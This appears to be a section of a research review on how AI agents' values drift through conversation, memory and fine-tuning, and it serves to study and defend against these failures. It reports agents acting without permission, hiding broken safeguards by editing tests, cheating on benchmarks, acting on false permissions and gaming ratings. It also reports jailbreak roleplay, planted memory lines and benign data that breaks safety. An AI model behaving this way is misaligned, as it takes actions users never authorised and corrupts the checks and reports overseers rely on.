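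**Ordinary conversations.** Other language models played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever of three frontier models played the user. The simulated users weren't trying to break the models' safeguards, though a user who insists that an AI is hiding its true self is still putting pressure on it.

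The team also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would willingly help with something harmful. They succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% for the same harmful questions without a character. Shifting the activations towards the assistant end made the jailbreaks much less effective.

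Position on the axis also correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often a model answered harmful questions on the next turn. But it doesn't measure values, since a model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the usual character makes bad behaviour possible but doesn't determine whether it happens.

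The team then tested an intervention called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it. If the position is at or above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes; otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ. The best settings, which capped a band of 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

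Capping also helped in conversations that contained no jailbreak. In one, a simulated user who mentioned a worried family became convinced that they had awakened the AI, and Qwen encouraged the belief. In others, Qwen and Llama supported a distressed user's withdrawal from other people and failed to recognise an emergency. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, the models gave more measured answers and suggested contact with others.

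These results fit the rank prediction, but the link is much less certain than they make it look. If each model's usual character is somewhat loose, and attacks and emotional conversations both act on that looseness, a looser model should move further in both. The 60% figure comes from 1,100 jailbreak attempts, while the evidence about other conversations comes from a few that the team chose or steered because they might go wrong. Capping could also help with both jailbreaks and emotional conversations even if they affect the model in different ways. The study doesn't check whether the model most vulnerable to jailbreaks drifted furthest in ordinary conversation, and three models would be too few to settle that.

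### Does position on the axis build up?

If many weak pushes add up, a model's position after ten turns should depend on all ten messages. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this by converting each user message into numbers that represent its meaning, then using those numbers to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

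Steady accumulation should produce nearly the opposite. Let P(t) be the position after turn t and u(t) the effect of that turn's message. If effects accumulate without fading,

P(t) = P(t−1) + u(t)

The message then accounts for the whole change since the last turn. If messages are unrelated to each other, it accounts for only 1/t of the variation in position, or 10% at the tenth turn. If nothing carries over,

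P(t) = u(t)

and the message accounts for all of the variation in position. It accounts for half the variation in change, because the change also depends on the previous message. Successive messages in a real conversation tend to be similar, which lowers that share further. If their effects have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10%. Other assumptions would fit the data too, but a model that mostly responds to the latest message fits much better than one that slowly accumulates pushes.

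A jailbreak conversation with Qwen fits as well, because the shift reversed more easily than a slowly accumulated one usually would. The first message told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and its position dropped below the assistant range. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into that range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

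Two things weaken this conclusion. Very small pushes could accumulate unnoticed, because they would explain little of a noisy change from one turn to the next. Effects can also build up through the conversation even if they don't build up in the model's internal state. A user who gets a warm reply may write something more personal next time, which moves the model further, so the latest message carries the effects of earlier ones.

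The conversations also lasted at most 15 turns, and the models had no persistent memory to carry an effect from one conversation to the next.

### Real sessions with thousands of steps

Much longer histories don't seem to change this result, at least for style. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly of coding, from 29 volunteers, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each. At various points, they copied the session so far into a model's context window and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it likes best. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect later measurements.

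When asked about its preferences in a fresh conversation, a model will often reply that it has none, but after a long session it may answer "Python". A language model rated such replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. The drift score was the difference between the ratings after meaningless filler text and after the real session. Nobody had tried to change the models, but on one representative session, 17 of 23 drifted by at least 0.30 points.

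The shift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. It also persisted through compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary to save space. Drift changed by an average of only −0.03 points across 169 compactions. Both findings are evidence against this kind of drift accumulating slowly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had similar effects, so the shift seems to come from reading real working sessions in general rather than from anything that happened in a particular one.

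Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the assistant end of the axis. This may not conflict with Ding and colleagues' result, because Lu and colleagues measured models while they were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions. A coding session might change a model's manner without affecting how it does the task. When Ding and colleagues shifted a model's activations along one axis, they didn't reproduce the behavioural scores, so that direction may not explain this kind of drift.

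The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average drift of 0.165 points, but some other judges disagreed even about the direction. Judges agreed more about the order of the models, and all five judge families placed Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them.

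A test of the rank prediction needs a stable order of models, and 23 models would be enough to start. A seeded-memory test on the same 23 would have about a 69% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The drift scores would need to improve first. Every model in the 23-model comparison read a transcript that Claude had produced, so the scores partly measure how readily a model picks up another model's manner. They also describe how a model talks about itself, which may not reflect how it acts. An agent can start naming a favourite programming language without becoming less careful with its user's money.

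## Experiments in which nobody tries to change the agent

Some experiments have no adversary. An agent does ordinary work, keeps a record of it, and later gets a different job. If it behaves badly in the new job, the cause is the lessons it drew from its own experience. Most of these studies are also closer to natural drift than debates or pressure tests are, because the earlier work influences the agent through memory instead of one long conversation.

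### How a routine chore became a standing rule

Liang and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. A model first completes a scripted, harmless session. It then uses a memory tool to write a note about the session, or the researchers keep the raw transcript instead. They load the note or transcript at the start of a new session and set a task to which the remembered preference doesn't apply. They also run the task with no memory. The right action is the same with or without the memory, so any increase in bad behaviour comes from the memory.

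In one set of sessions, the user asked for one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user used one of six phrasings to tell it to stop asking. That gave 120 sessions per model.

The later tasks were 300 simulated scenarios. A model judge rated their stakes at a median of 9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the scenarios, an agent that looks around will find a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, the agent can find the problem itself by running an optional check. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking.

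Without memory, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes as memory, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 applied it in none of ten runs without memory, and in all ten runs with a note it had written after deleting some benchmark results.

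The notes came only from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, about as much as they affected coding. They also led agents to skip checks that wouldn't have interrupted the user, even though the user had complained only about interruptions.

This is partly a mistake about authority, because an agent with such a note may believe it has permission to act. In a version of the experiment that comes closer to value drift, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed on that chore instead of waiving confirmation. A judge classified 77% to 99% of each model's notes as standing goals, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to the chore. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%. The agents gave speed more weight relative to caution, and the change carried over into a new session.

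### Over-broad writing and over-broad application

Liang and colleagues distinguish over-broad writing from over-broad application with three sets of situations. For a history H, a memory m and an agent π:

- sc(H) contains the situations in which the lesson of the history is justified.
- sc(m) contains the situations that the wording of the memory covers.
- sc_π(m) contains the situations in which the agent acts on the memory.

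Writing a memory m is over-broad if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Applying the memory is over-broad if the agent acts on it in a situation outside both sc(m) and sc(H).

Their minimal example has one context, c₀, in which acting without checking is fine. Everywhere else it does harm. The agent can keep the context in its note or drop it:

m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

Suppose the agent takes the remembered action in every situation its note covers and in no others. It then never does harm with m_full, but with m_gist it does harm whenever the situation x isn't c₀, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀). If a tenth of its later work resembles the original chore, that rate is 90%. The remembered action is still correct for the original chore, and the agent has lost only the condition attached to it.

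A raw transcript is the history itself, so any unsafe action it causes is over-broad application. Transcripts raised the unsafe-action rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and notes usually raised it further. The difference between notes and transcripts isn't a clean measure of over-broad writing, because a short rule may be easier to follow than a long transcript. When working through a batch of decisions already marked as reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had transcripts or notes.

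Dangerous notes are hard to identify by reading them. Notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Only 15% of the permission notes written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 contained a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% of those written by the Claude models, but GPT-5.6's notes still increased unsafe actions on every group of tasks.

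### Kindness, rigour and repaired tests

In other sessions, a user asked for kindness after a painful event, or complained that lenient feedback had let errors through. Notes from the requests for kindness made models favour the user's work. With them, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when told the user wrote it, up from 21%. Notes from the requests for rigour made models too harsh. With them, Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of the user's sound arguments, up from about 1%.

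These opposite shifts are useful because Liang and colleagues mainly compare models given notes with models given no memory, rather than with models given neutral notes. Extra text alone might make a model less accurate, but it wouldn't make the model kinder after one conversation and harsher after another.

The third set of sessions involved software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. The code was correct and locked, and its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such repairs, the agent's notes often included an instruction to change the test whenever the code failed it.

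The researchers then tested the reverse situation in 50 cases, in which the test was right and the locked code was a broken safeguard. One permission check, for example, gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. The correct response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. With notes, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 each made the test stop detecting the defect in more than three-quarters of episodes, compared with 12% or less without memory.

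The study also used 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions forbid changing the tests. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. With notes, cheating rose by 4 percentage points in Sonnet 4.6, 16 in Sonnet 5, 19 in Opus 4.7 and 45 in Opus 4.8. Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, cheated in 18% of runs without memory and 19% with notes.

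The number of sessions mattered a lot for some models. After one repair, Opus 4.7 hid 10.5% of the broken safeguards, slightly fewer than without memory. After five repairs it hid 69.8%. Someone who tested this model by planting a single entry could easily have concluded that it was stable. But hiding didn't always increase with more sessions. Opus 4.8 hid 8.0% after five repairs, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. Each figure comes from only six notes, so one or two unusual notes could account for the jump.

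These results show that harmless work can cause serious failures, but they don't measure how often drift happens naturally. The researchers scripted the sessions, loaded the notes automatically and chose later tasks on which the remembered habit would do harm. A real agent spends much of its time on tasks where the habit is harmless, and its software may not retrieve the note. Five of the six models also come from Anthropic, and most of the histories are one session long.

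### Is susceptibility one trait?

A single susceptibility score makes sense only if the agents that change most in one respect also change most in others. As a small test of this, the table ranks the five Claude models by how much their own notes affected them, with 1 for the most affected. The first column uses the tasks on which the agent should have asked the user.

| Model | Acting without asking | Hiding broken safeguards | Cheating on ImpossibleBench | Faulting sound arguments |
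|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fable 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Spearman's correlation between the first two columns is 0.7. With five models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The other five pairs of columns have correlations between −0.2 and 0.3, and the average over all six pairs is about 0.2.

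Some of the reversals are too large to be scoring noise. Permission notes raised unsafe actions by 80 percentage points in Sonnet 4.6 and by 14 in Opus 4.8. Notes about test repairs raised cheating by 4 points in Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 in Opus 4.8. Fable 5 appears almost unaffected in three columns, but after users asked for rigour it reported flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, up from 4% or less. Testing it only on permissions and cheating would not have revealed this.

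Fable 5's resistance to cheating also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. Many ImpossibleBench runs reached the limit of 300 messages, and Liang and colleagues counted these as honest. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose more (from 22% to 34%) than Opus 4.7's (from 88% to 95%). Opus 4.7's rate had little room to rise, so this ranking isn't clearly better than the original one, but it shows that a ranking of five models can easily change with the counting method.

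Each model also wrote its own notes, so a model may rank high because it writes broad notes, follows them too readily, or both. These tendencies could be separate traits even within one type of task.

Larger studies of safety benchmarks have produced conflicting results on whether models have one underlying level of safety. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measures 37 alignment behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and finds a general factor behind them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that one factor explains only 47% of the variation among 134 models on eight benchmarks, and that three factors explain 77%.

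Even a strong general factor wouldn't settle the question, because these studies measure how models behave now, not how easily they change. Four models started with ImpossibleBench scores within two percentage points of each other and ended with very different scores. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models whose weights change through training by reward. Most of the seven safety benchmarks it examines don't predict which models will become misaligned. Scores for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, do predict it, but only where training rewards a model for guessing the user's preference.

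So susceptibility is probably not one trait. A test may still predict drift in the kind of behavior it measures, such as asking for permission.

### Planted and ordinary notes in the same models

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) exposed the same five models to both a planted preference and ordinary ones. Cahyono asked the models 100 everyday questions whose answers should include a warning or some other critical fact. For example, a user with an attached garage might ask where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer should mention carbon monoxide.

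In the planted condition, the model had earlier summarised a web page containing one line addressed to AI assistants that described the user as wanting very short answers and no warnings. In another condition, the model's memory recorded that the user liked short, simple answers. In a third, the user had mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers, and the model wrote its own note. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers that omitted something critical.

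| Model | Planted line | Stated preference | Model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +77 | +15 | +7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +71 | +47 | +14 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +23 | +17 | +7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | +7 | +3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | +10 | +5 |

The three models that acted on the planted line also changed more than the other two in both remaining columns, which is some of the better evidence for the rank prediction. With five models, that split would occur by chance in any one column one time in ten.

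However, the measured effect of a deliberate attack doesn't set an upper limit on unintended drift. Haiku and Luna ignored the planted line, but an ordinary preference for short answers in memory still made them leave out warnings. A tester who ran only the attack could have wrongly concluded that memory couldn't have this effect. The attack missed it partly because Haiku never saved the planted line, so the test measured Haiku's caution about strangers' text rather than how it would use such a note once saved. A tester can avoid this problem by writing directly into memory.

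The last column is less reliable than it looks because its baseline had no earlier chat. When Cahyono compared the notes with notes from the same chat without the remark about anxiety, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Some agents not only record what users want but also draw lessons from their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how safety changes when such agents improve themselves. They call unintended harmful change "misevolution" and looked for it in an agent's memory, weights, tools and workflow.

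Their clearest memory result comes from a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4% with the summaries in its context window. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals only to 66.9%.

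That comparison doesn't rule out an effect of extra text, but a similar study does. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents collected experience from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. All seven models obeyed more of these requests with the experience than without it, on all three safety tests. On one web test, OpenAI's GPT-4o obeyed 37% of the requests before it gathered experience and 51% after. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, it obeyed 38%.

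Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to a bias towards action. A record of successful work shows an agent how to get things done but almost never when to stop. Each entry is harmless, but they all push the agent in the same direction, so their effects can add up to a large drift. Retrieving more entries at once made GPT-4o less safe. The drift also involves real values, since the agent gives more weight to finishing a task and less to avoiding harm.

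The results are also evidence against a single trait that makes a model prone to drift in every setting. On the web test, Qwen3-235B's rate of obeying harmful requests rose by 14 points, tied for the largest increase of the seven models. In the household setting it rose by 3.3 points, the smallest increase. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the smallest increase on the web test and the second largest in the household setting. Differences of a few points may be noise, but a model's increase on the web test didn't predict its increase in the household setting.

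This kind of drift can also happen suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The experiment used one model and ten questions per test, so it shows that sudden drift is possible but not how common it is.

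The same study also ran something close to a seeded-memory test. The researchers gave seven models 40 hand-written sets of past experiences in which a habit, such as reassuring patients, had earned good feedback. Some of the strongest models then put the habit ahead of the user's interests in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without memory. The long simulation used only one model, so it can't show whether the hand-written cases rank models correctly.

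The other routes are harder to classify as changes in values:

- **Weights:** models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, and tests at regular intervals over 200 training steps showed a gradual decline. This may be value drift, and no entry in memory records it.
- **Workflow:** an automatic optimiser rearranged the steps of a coding agent, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts and tended to pick the most detailed, which was sometimes the most harmful. The underlying model hadn't changed.
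- **Tools:** agents wrote or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This is mostly a failure of competence.

### Permissions that nobody gave

An agent whose values haven't changed can still do something its user never allowed if its records wrongly list it as allowed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduces EAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures this. One model, the writer, reads a company's history of permissions and changes to them and turns it into a memory. Another model, the executor, sees only that memory and decides whether to carry out a request. A hidden ledger records what the company really authorised. The histories contain misleading statements of the sort found in any office, but no attacker.

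In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee up to $6,000, and a later change limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then happens to list the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds refreshments to the permission, and the executor approves a $6,000 order for refreshments.

Seven writers and two executors worked on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Errors were rare when the writer read the whole history at once, but common when it updated its memory bit by bit, as a deployed agent would. With structured records, executors carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorised requests in the first case and 27.7% in the second. At worst, the memory wrongly showed 45.4% of unauthorised requests as authorised.

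Once a false permission was in memory, executors acted on it 99.0% of the time. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the executors carried out only one unauthorised request in 390 trials. They had also made no mistakes in a preliminary test with perfect memories. The executors' values and judgement seem to have been fine, and the errors came from the false permissions in memory.

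An agent's own activity can also add false permissions. In another experiment, the researchers added a line to the history each time the executor acted or declined, and the writer updated its memory from that history. Over three rounds, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with four when the log lines were neutral. The errors increased unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points. They had a larger effect on legitimate work, reducing the share of legitimate requests that executors carried out by 14.3 points.

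### Rules that lose their conditions

Agents often rewrite old experience into shorter lessons, a process called consolidation. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated consolidation damages useful memories. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and update its memory after each puzzle. Its accuracy on those puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When the model consolidated all the solutions in one update, accuracy stayed at 100%.

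The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the loss because the team had picked puzzles that the model got right. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a fairer estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten passes of consolidation. The model solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs without memory, but it never solved 13 of them with consolidated memory.

Rewriting the lessons caused much of the drop in accuracy. In a longer experiment, accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary consolidation, 64.0% when the model could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records.

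One reason is that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. In a web summary of the study, lead author Zhang describes an agent that solved simulated science tasks and then recorded that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, a fire or an oven, which is poor advice for freezing water. The agent in Liang and colleagues' minimal example makes the same error, keeping the action and dropping the context.

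Zhang and colleagues measured only competence, so their results don't show that an agent's values changed. But a note that lets an agent skip confirmation "when deleting scratch files" could lose that condition in the same way.

### What a seeded entry leaves out

A tester who writes an entry and plants it measures how the agent reads. In ordinary use, the agent also has to write the entry. For a false permission, the chance of an unauthorised action is

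P(the agent writes it) × P(the agent acts on it, once written)

Seeding a false permission tests only how often an agent acts on one, not how often it writes one itself. Suppose agent A writes false permissions in 5% of cases and acts on 99% of them, while agent B writes them in 25% of cases and acts on 60%. A looks more susceptible in the seeded test, but in ordinary use it would act on a false permission in about 5% of cases, compared with 15% for B.

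EAL-Bench suggests that this is a practical problem. Swapping one executor for the other changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than a percentage point in each field. Changing the writer had a much larger effect, with average rates ranging from 6.6% to 23.0%. A test that planted false permissions would have shown that the executors were almost equally bad, but it would not have detected the difference between the writers.

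Hand-written entries would therefore miss several ways that drift arises naturally. They skip the steps in which an agent broadens a user's instruction, drops a rule's conditions in later rewrites, or mistakes its own past actions for permission. Some failures also leave no entry to plant, such as when an agent never records that a user has withdrawn a permission. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes a hypothetical agent that writes a procedure for a routine health check, follows it in a later session and exposes passwords. A tester would have to think of that procedure before planting it.

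Instead of writing the entries, a tester could run an agent through ordinary work, collect the notes it writes and plant them in fresh copies. Liang and colleagues did essentially this, and the notes kept their effect in a new session. A tester can also transfer a whole memory. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gave one agent in a simulated society the memory and conversation history of another. The agent had been completely inactive in the control run, but with the other agent's memory it took four actions and dealt with six partners. In all 43 turns it behaved more like the agent whose memory it carried. Copying the whole memory also preserves its omissions, such as the agent's failure to record that a permission was withdrawn.

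This reply covers most of what agents store as text, but not changes in weights or workflow. Planting notes still doesn't measure how often an agent would write such notes itself, so the tester has to count them during the ordinary work. That work must also go on long enough for harmful notes to appear, which took more than one test repair for Opus 4.7.

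## Experiments in which the adversary may use only harmless material

In a few studies, an adversary chooses what an agent takes in but may use only harmless items, most of which could plausibly turn up in ordinary use. The adversary's possible sequences of inputs are therefore close to those an agent could encounter naturally, so the strongest results come closer than those of any other attack to the worst case in ordinary use.

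These studies can also show how much the adversary's choice adds. Suppose an agent drifts by D_sel after it takes in harmless items that an adversary selected, and by D_ran after the same number of harmless items drawn at random. The selection gap is

G = D_sel − D_ran

If D_sel is 0.50 and D_ran is 0.45, ordinary material causes nearly all the damage without the adversary's selection. If D_ran is zero, the selection causes the whole effect. Because models and measures differ between papers, comparing gaps within a study is safer than comparing raw scores across studies.

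### Ordinary preferences in memory

Dabas and colleagues' study of tool settings comes close to this comparison. In all eight models, memories of ordinary traits such as impatience or thrift worsened far more settings than neutral memories did.

But the neutral memories contain no preferences that could affect the task, whereas a random sample of what real users tell their agents would contain plenty. The difference between the two conditions therefore probably overstates how much selection adds.

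The swapped memories are a better comparison because they express the same trait but were written for a different task. Gemini-3.1-Pro drifted by 0.74 with memories tailored to the task and by 0.63 with swapped ones, while GPT-5.4 drifted by 0.43 and 0.18. The tailored test ranked the two models correctly but understated the difference between them. Gemini drifted 1.7 times as much as GPT-5.4 with tailored memories and 3.6 times as much with swapped ones.

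Even the swapped sets lean entirely one way, and nobody knows how many users have memories this one-sided. Dabas and colleagues say their benchmark measures "susceptibility, not prevalence". If one user in ten had such memories and the rest had neutral ones, average drift on these tasks would be about 0.06 for Gemini and 0.02 for GPT-5.4.

The team estimated how many real tools have settings that could drift. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools. The team then tried to cause drift in a sample of each group, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. Applied to all the scanned tools, these rates suggest that about one in seven is vulnerable to tailored memories.

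A defence can also make the test less informative. The team tried a filter that discards memories irrelevant to the user's request. The benchmark cleanly separates private life from work, and there the filter removed every biased memory. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones and discarded 39% of the relevant ones. An agent with this filter should show almost no drift on the benchmark but could still drift in ordinary use.

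### Harmless experiences that do damage together

In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that experiences that look harmless individually can together lead an agent to comply with harmful requests. Their attack succeeded 86% of the time on average across two models and two kinds of memory system.

The attacker also reworded the final request, which explains part of that figure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reworded request succeeded 26% to 31% of the time by itself and 87% to 91% of the time with the attacker's experiences in memory. The study has no control in which the agent receives the same number of randomly chosen harmless experiences, ideally on related subjects, before the same request. It therefore can't show how much of the roughly 60-point increase came from the attacker's particular combination of experiences.

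The attack had limited success when the agent kept only a small part of the attacker's set of experiences, and success rose fastest as the set neared completion. An agent might therefore pick up several of these experiences in ordinary use without much effect. The attack also became gradually less successful as the agent's store of earlier, ordinary experiences grew, but it remained highly effective.

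Zhao and colleagues report the closest figures for unselected experience. On one web test, seven models obeyed harmful requests 6 to 14 percentage points more often when they had experience from ordinary tasks. That is far less than 60, though the models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison. When the team let agents keep learning from harmless household tasks, no model returned to its initial level of safety, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

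### Harmless training data

Some agents may eventually learn by changing their weights. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Researchers fine-tune a model on harmless questions and answers, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests. A lasting loss of refusals is arguably value drift, because avoiding harm now has less influence on the model's behavior.

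Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that selected benign examples damaged a model's safety far more than random ones. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers. Another model then scored its replies to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average score was 1.18 before fine-tuning and barely changed after training on random examples (1.13 with Alpaca and 1.21 with Dolly). With selected examples, it rose to 3.47 and 3.71, about the same as after training on openly harmful data (3.55).

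Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on ordinary data can seriously damage a model's safety even when nobody selects the examples for that purpose. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 75.4% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. In a separate comparison, it complied with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples, and with 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on the selection method, after fine-tuning on 100 examples selected to do the least damage.

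The different measures can't explain this disagreement. Both teams used the same collection of harmful requests. If 76% of replies were unsafe and each of those scored at least 2, the average score would be at least 1.76, well above the 1.13 and 1.21 that Guan and colleagues found for random data. The models and training settings also differed, and settings can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training on 100 ordinary examples, the model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, but after 5,000 it complied with 44.8%.

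In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of harmless data on the same three models: ordinary Alpaca examples, 100 examples that an earlier team had selected from Alpaca, and requests that they had rewritten so that training on them would weaken safety. An automated content check flagged none of the rewritten examples as harmful. The table shows harmfulness scores from the two studies that used a five-point scale, though they used different harmful requests.

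| Study and model | Ordinary data | Selected data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B (Alpaca) | 1.13 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Guan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B (Dolly) | 1.21 | 3.71 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.82 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.56 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.08 |

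Guan and colleagues found a gap of at least 2.3 points between selected and ordinary data, while Wang and colleagues found a gap of less than half a point. The earlier team's selection method scored 3.52 when Guan and colleagues tried it on Llama-2, so the method isn't simply weak. The gap depends on the model and training set-up, so a tester can't assume that a gap measured in another study will apply to their own.

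In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100 ordinary examples, and its score hardly changed (from 1.01 to 1.00). Ordinary data did much more damage in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The training method probably explains much of this difference, since the small change fits what Guo and colleagues found with LoRA.

The rewritten requests are harmless but not natural, because somebody wrote them to weaken a model's safety. They also had their full effect only when they were most of the data. When Wang and colleagues raised the requests' share of a 1,000-example dataset from 10% to 100%, most of the increase in harmfulness came above 70%. Examples selected from an existing dataset are better evidence about ordinary use, because people train models on that dataset.

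Small gaps may be noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models repeatedly on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, two of the resulting models complied with 73% and 82% of harmful requests. The difference between 1.00 and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B therefore shouldn't count as a selection gap.

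A model that starts out safer doesn't necessarily drift less, either. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a little extra safety training, it complied with none of the harmful requests. After training on 100 ordinary examples, it complied with 85.7%, more than the original model did. Training on ten safety examples brought the figure back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turned this recognition into a refusal.

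### What the size of the gap says about prediction

When the gap between D_sel and D_ran is small, as with Gemini's tool settings, the result of an attack is a reasonable estimate of what the same amount of ordinary material would do. The tester then hardly needs an adversary, because a random draw takes less effort and gives nearly the same result. A small gap isn't reassuring in itself, since both values could be high.

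When the gap is large, a high score under attack is weak evidence of the size of natural drift. Random examples had no measurable effect on Llama-2, though its score of 3.47 under attack would by itself suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is dangerous.

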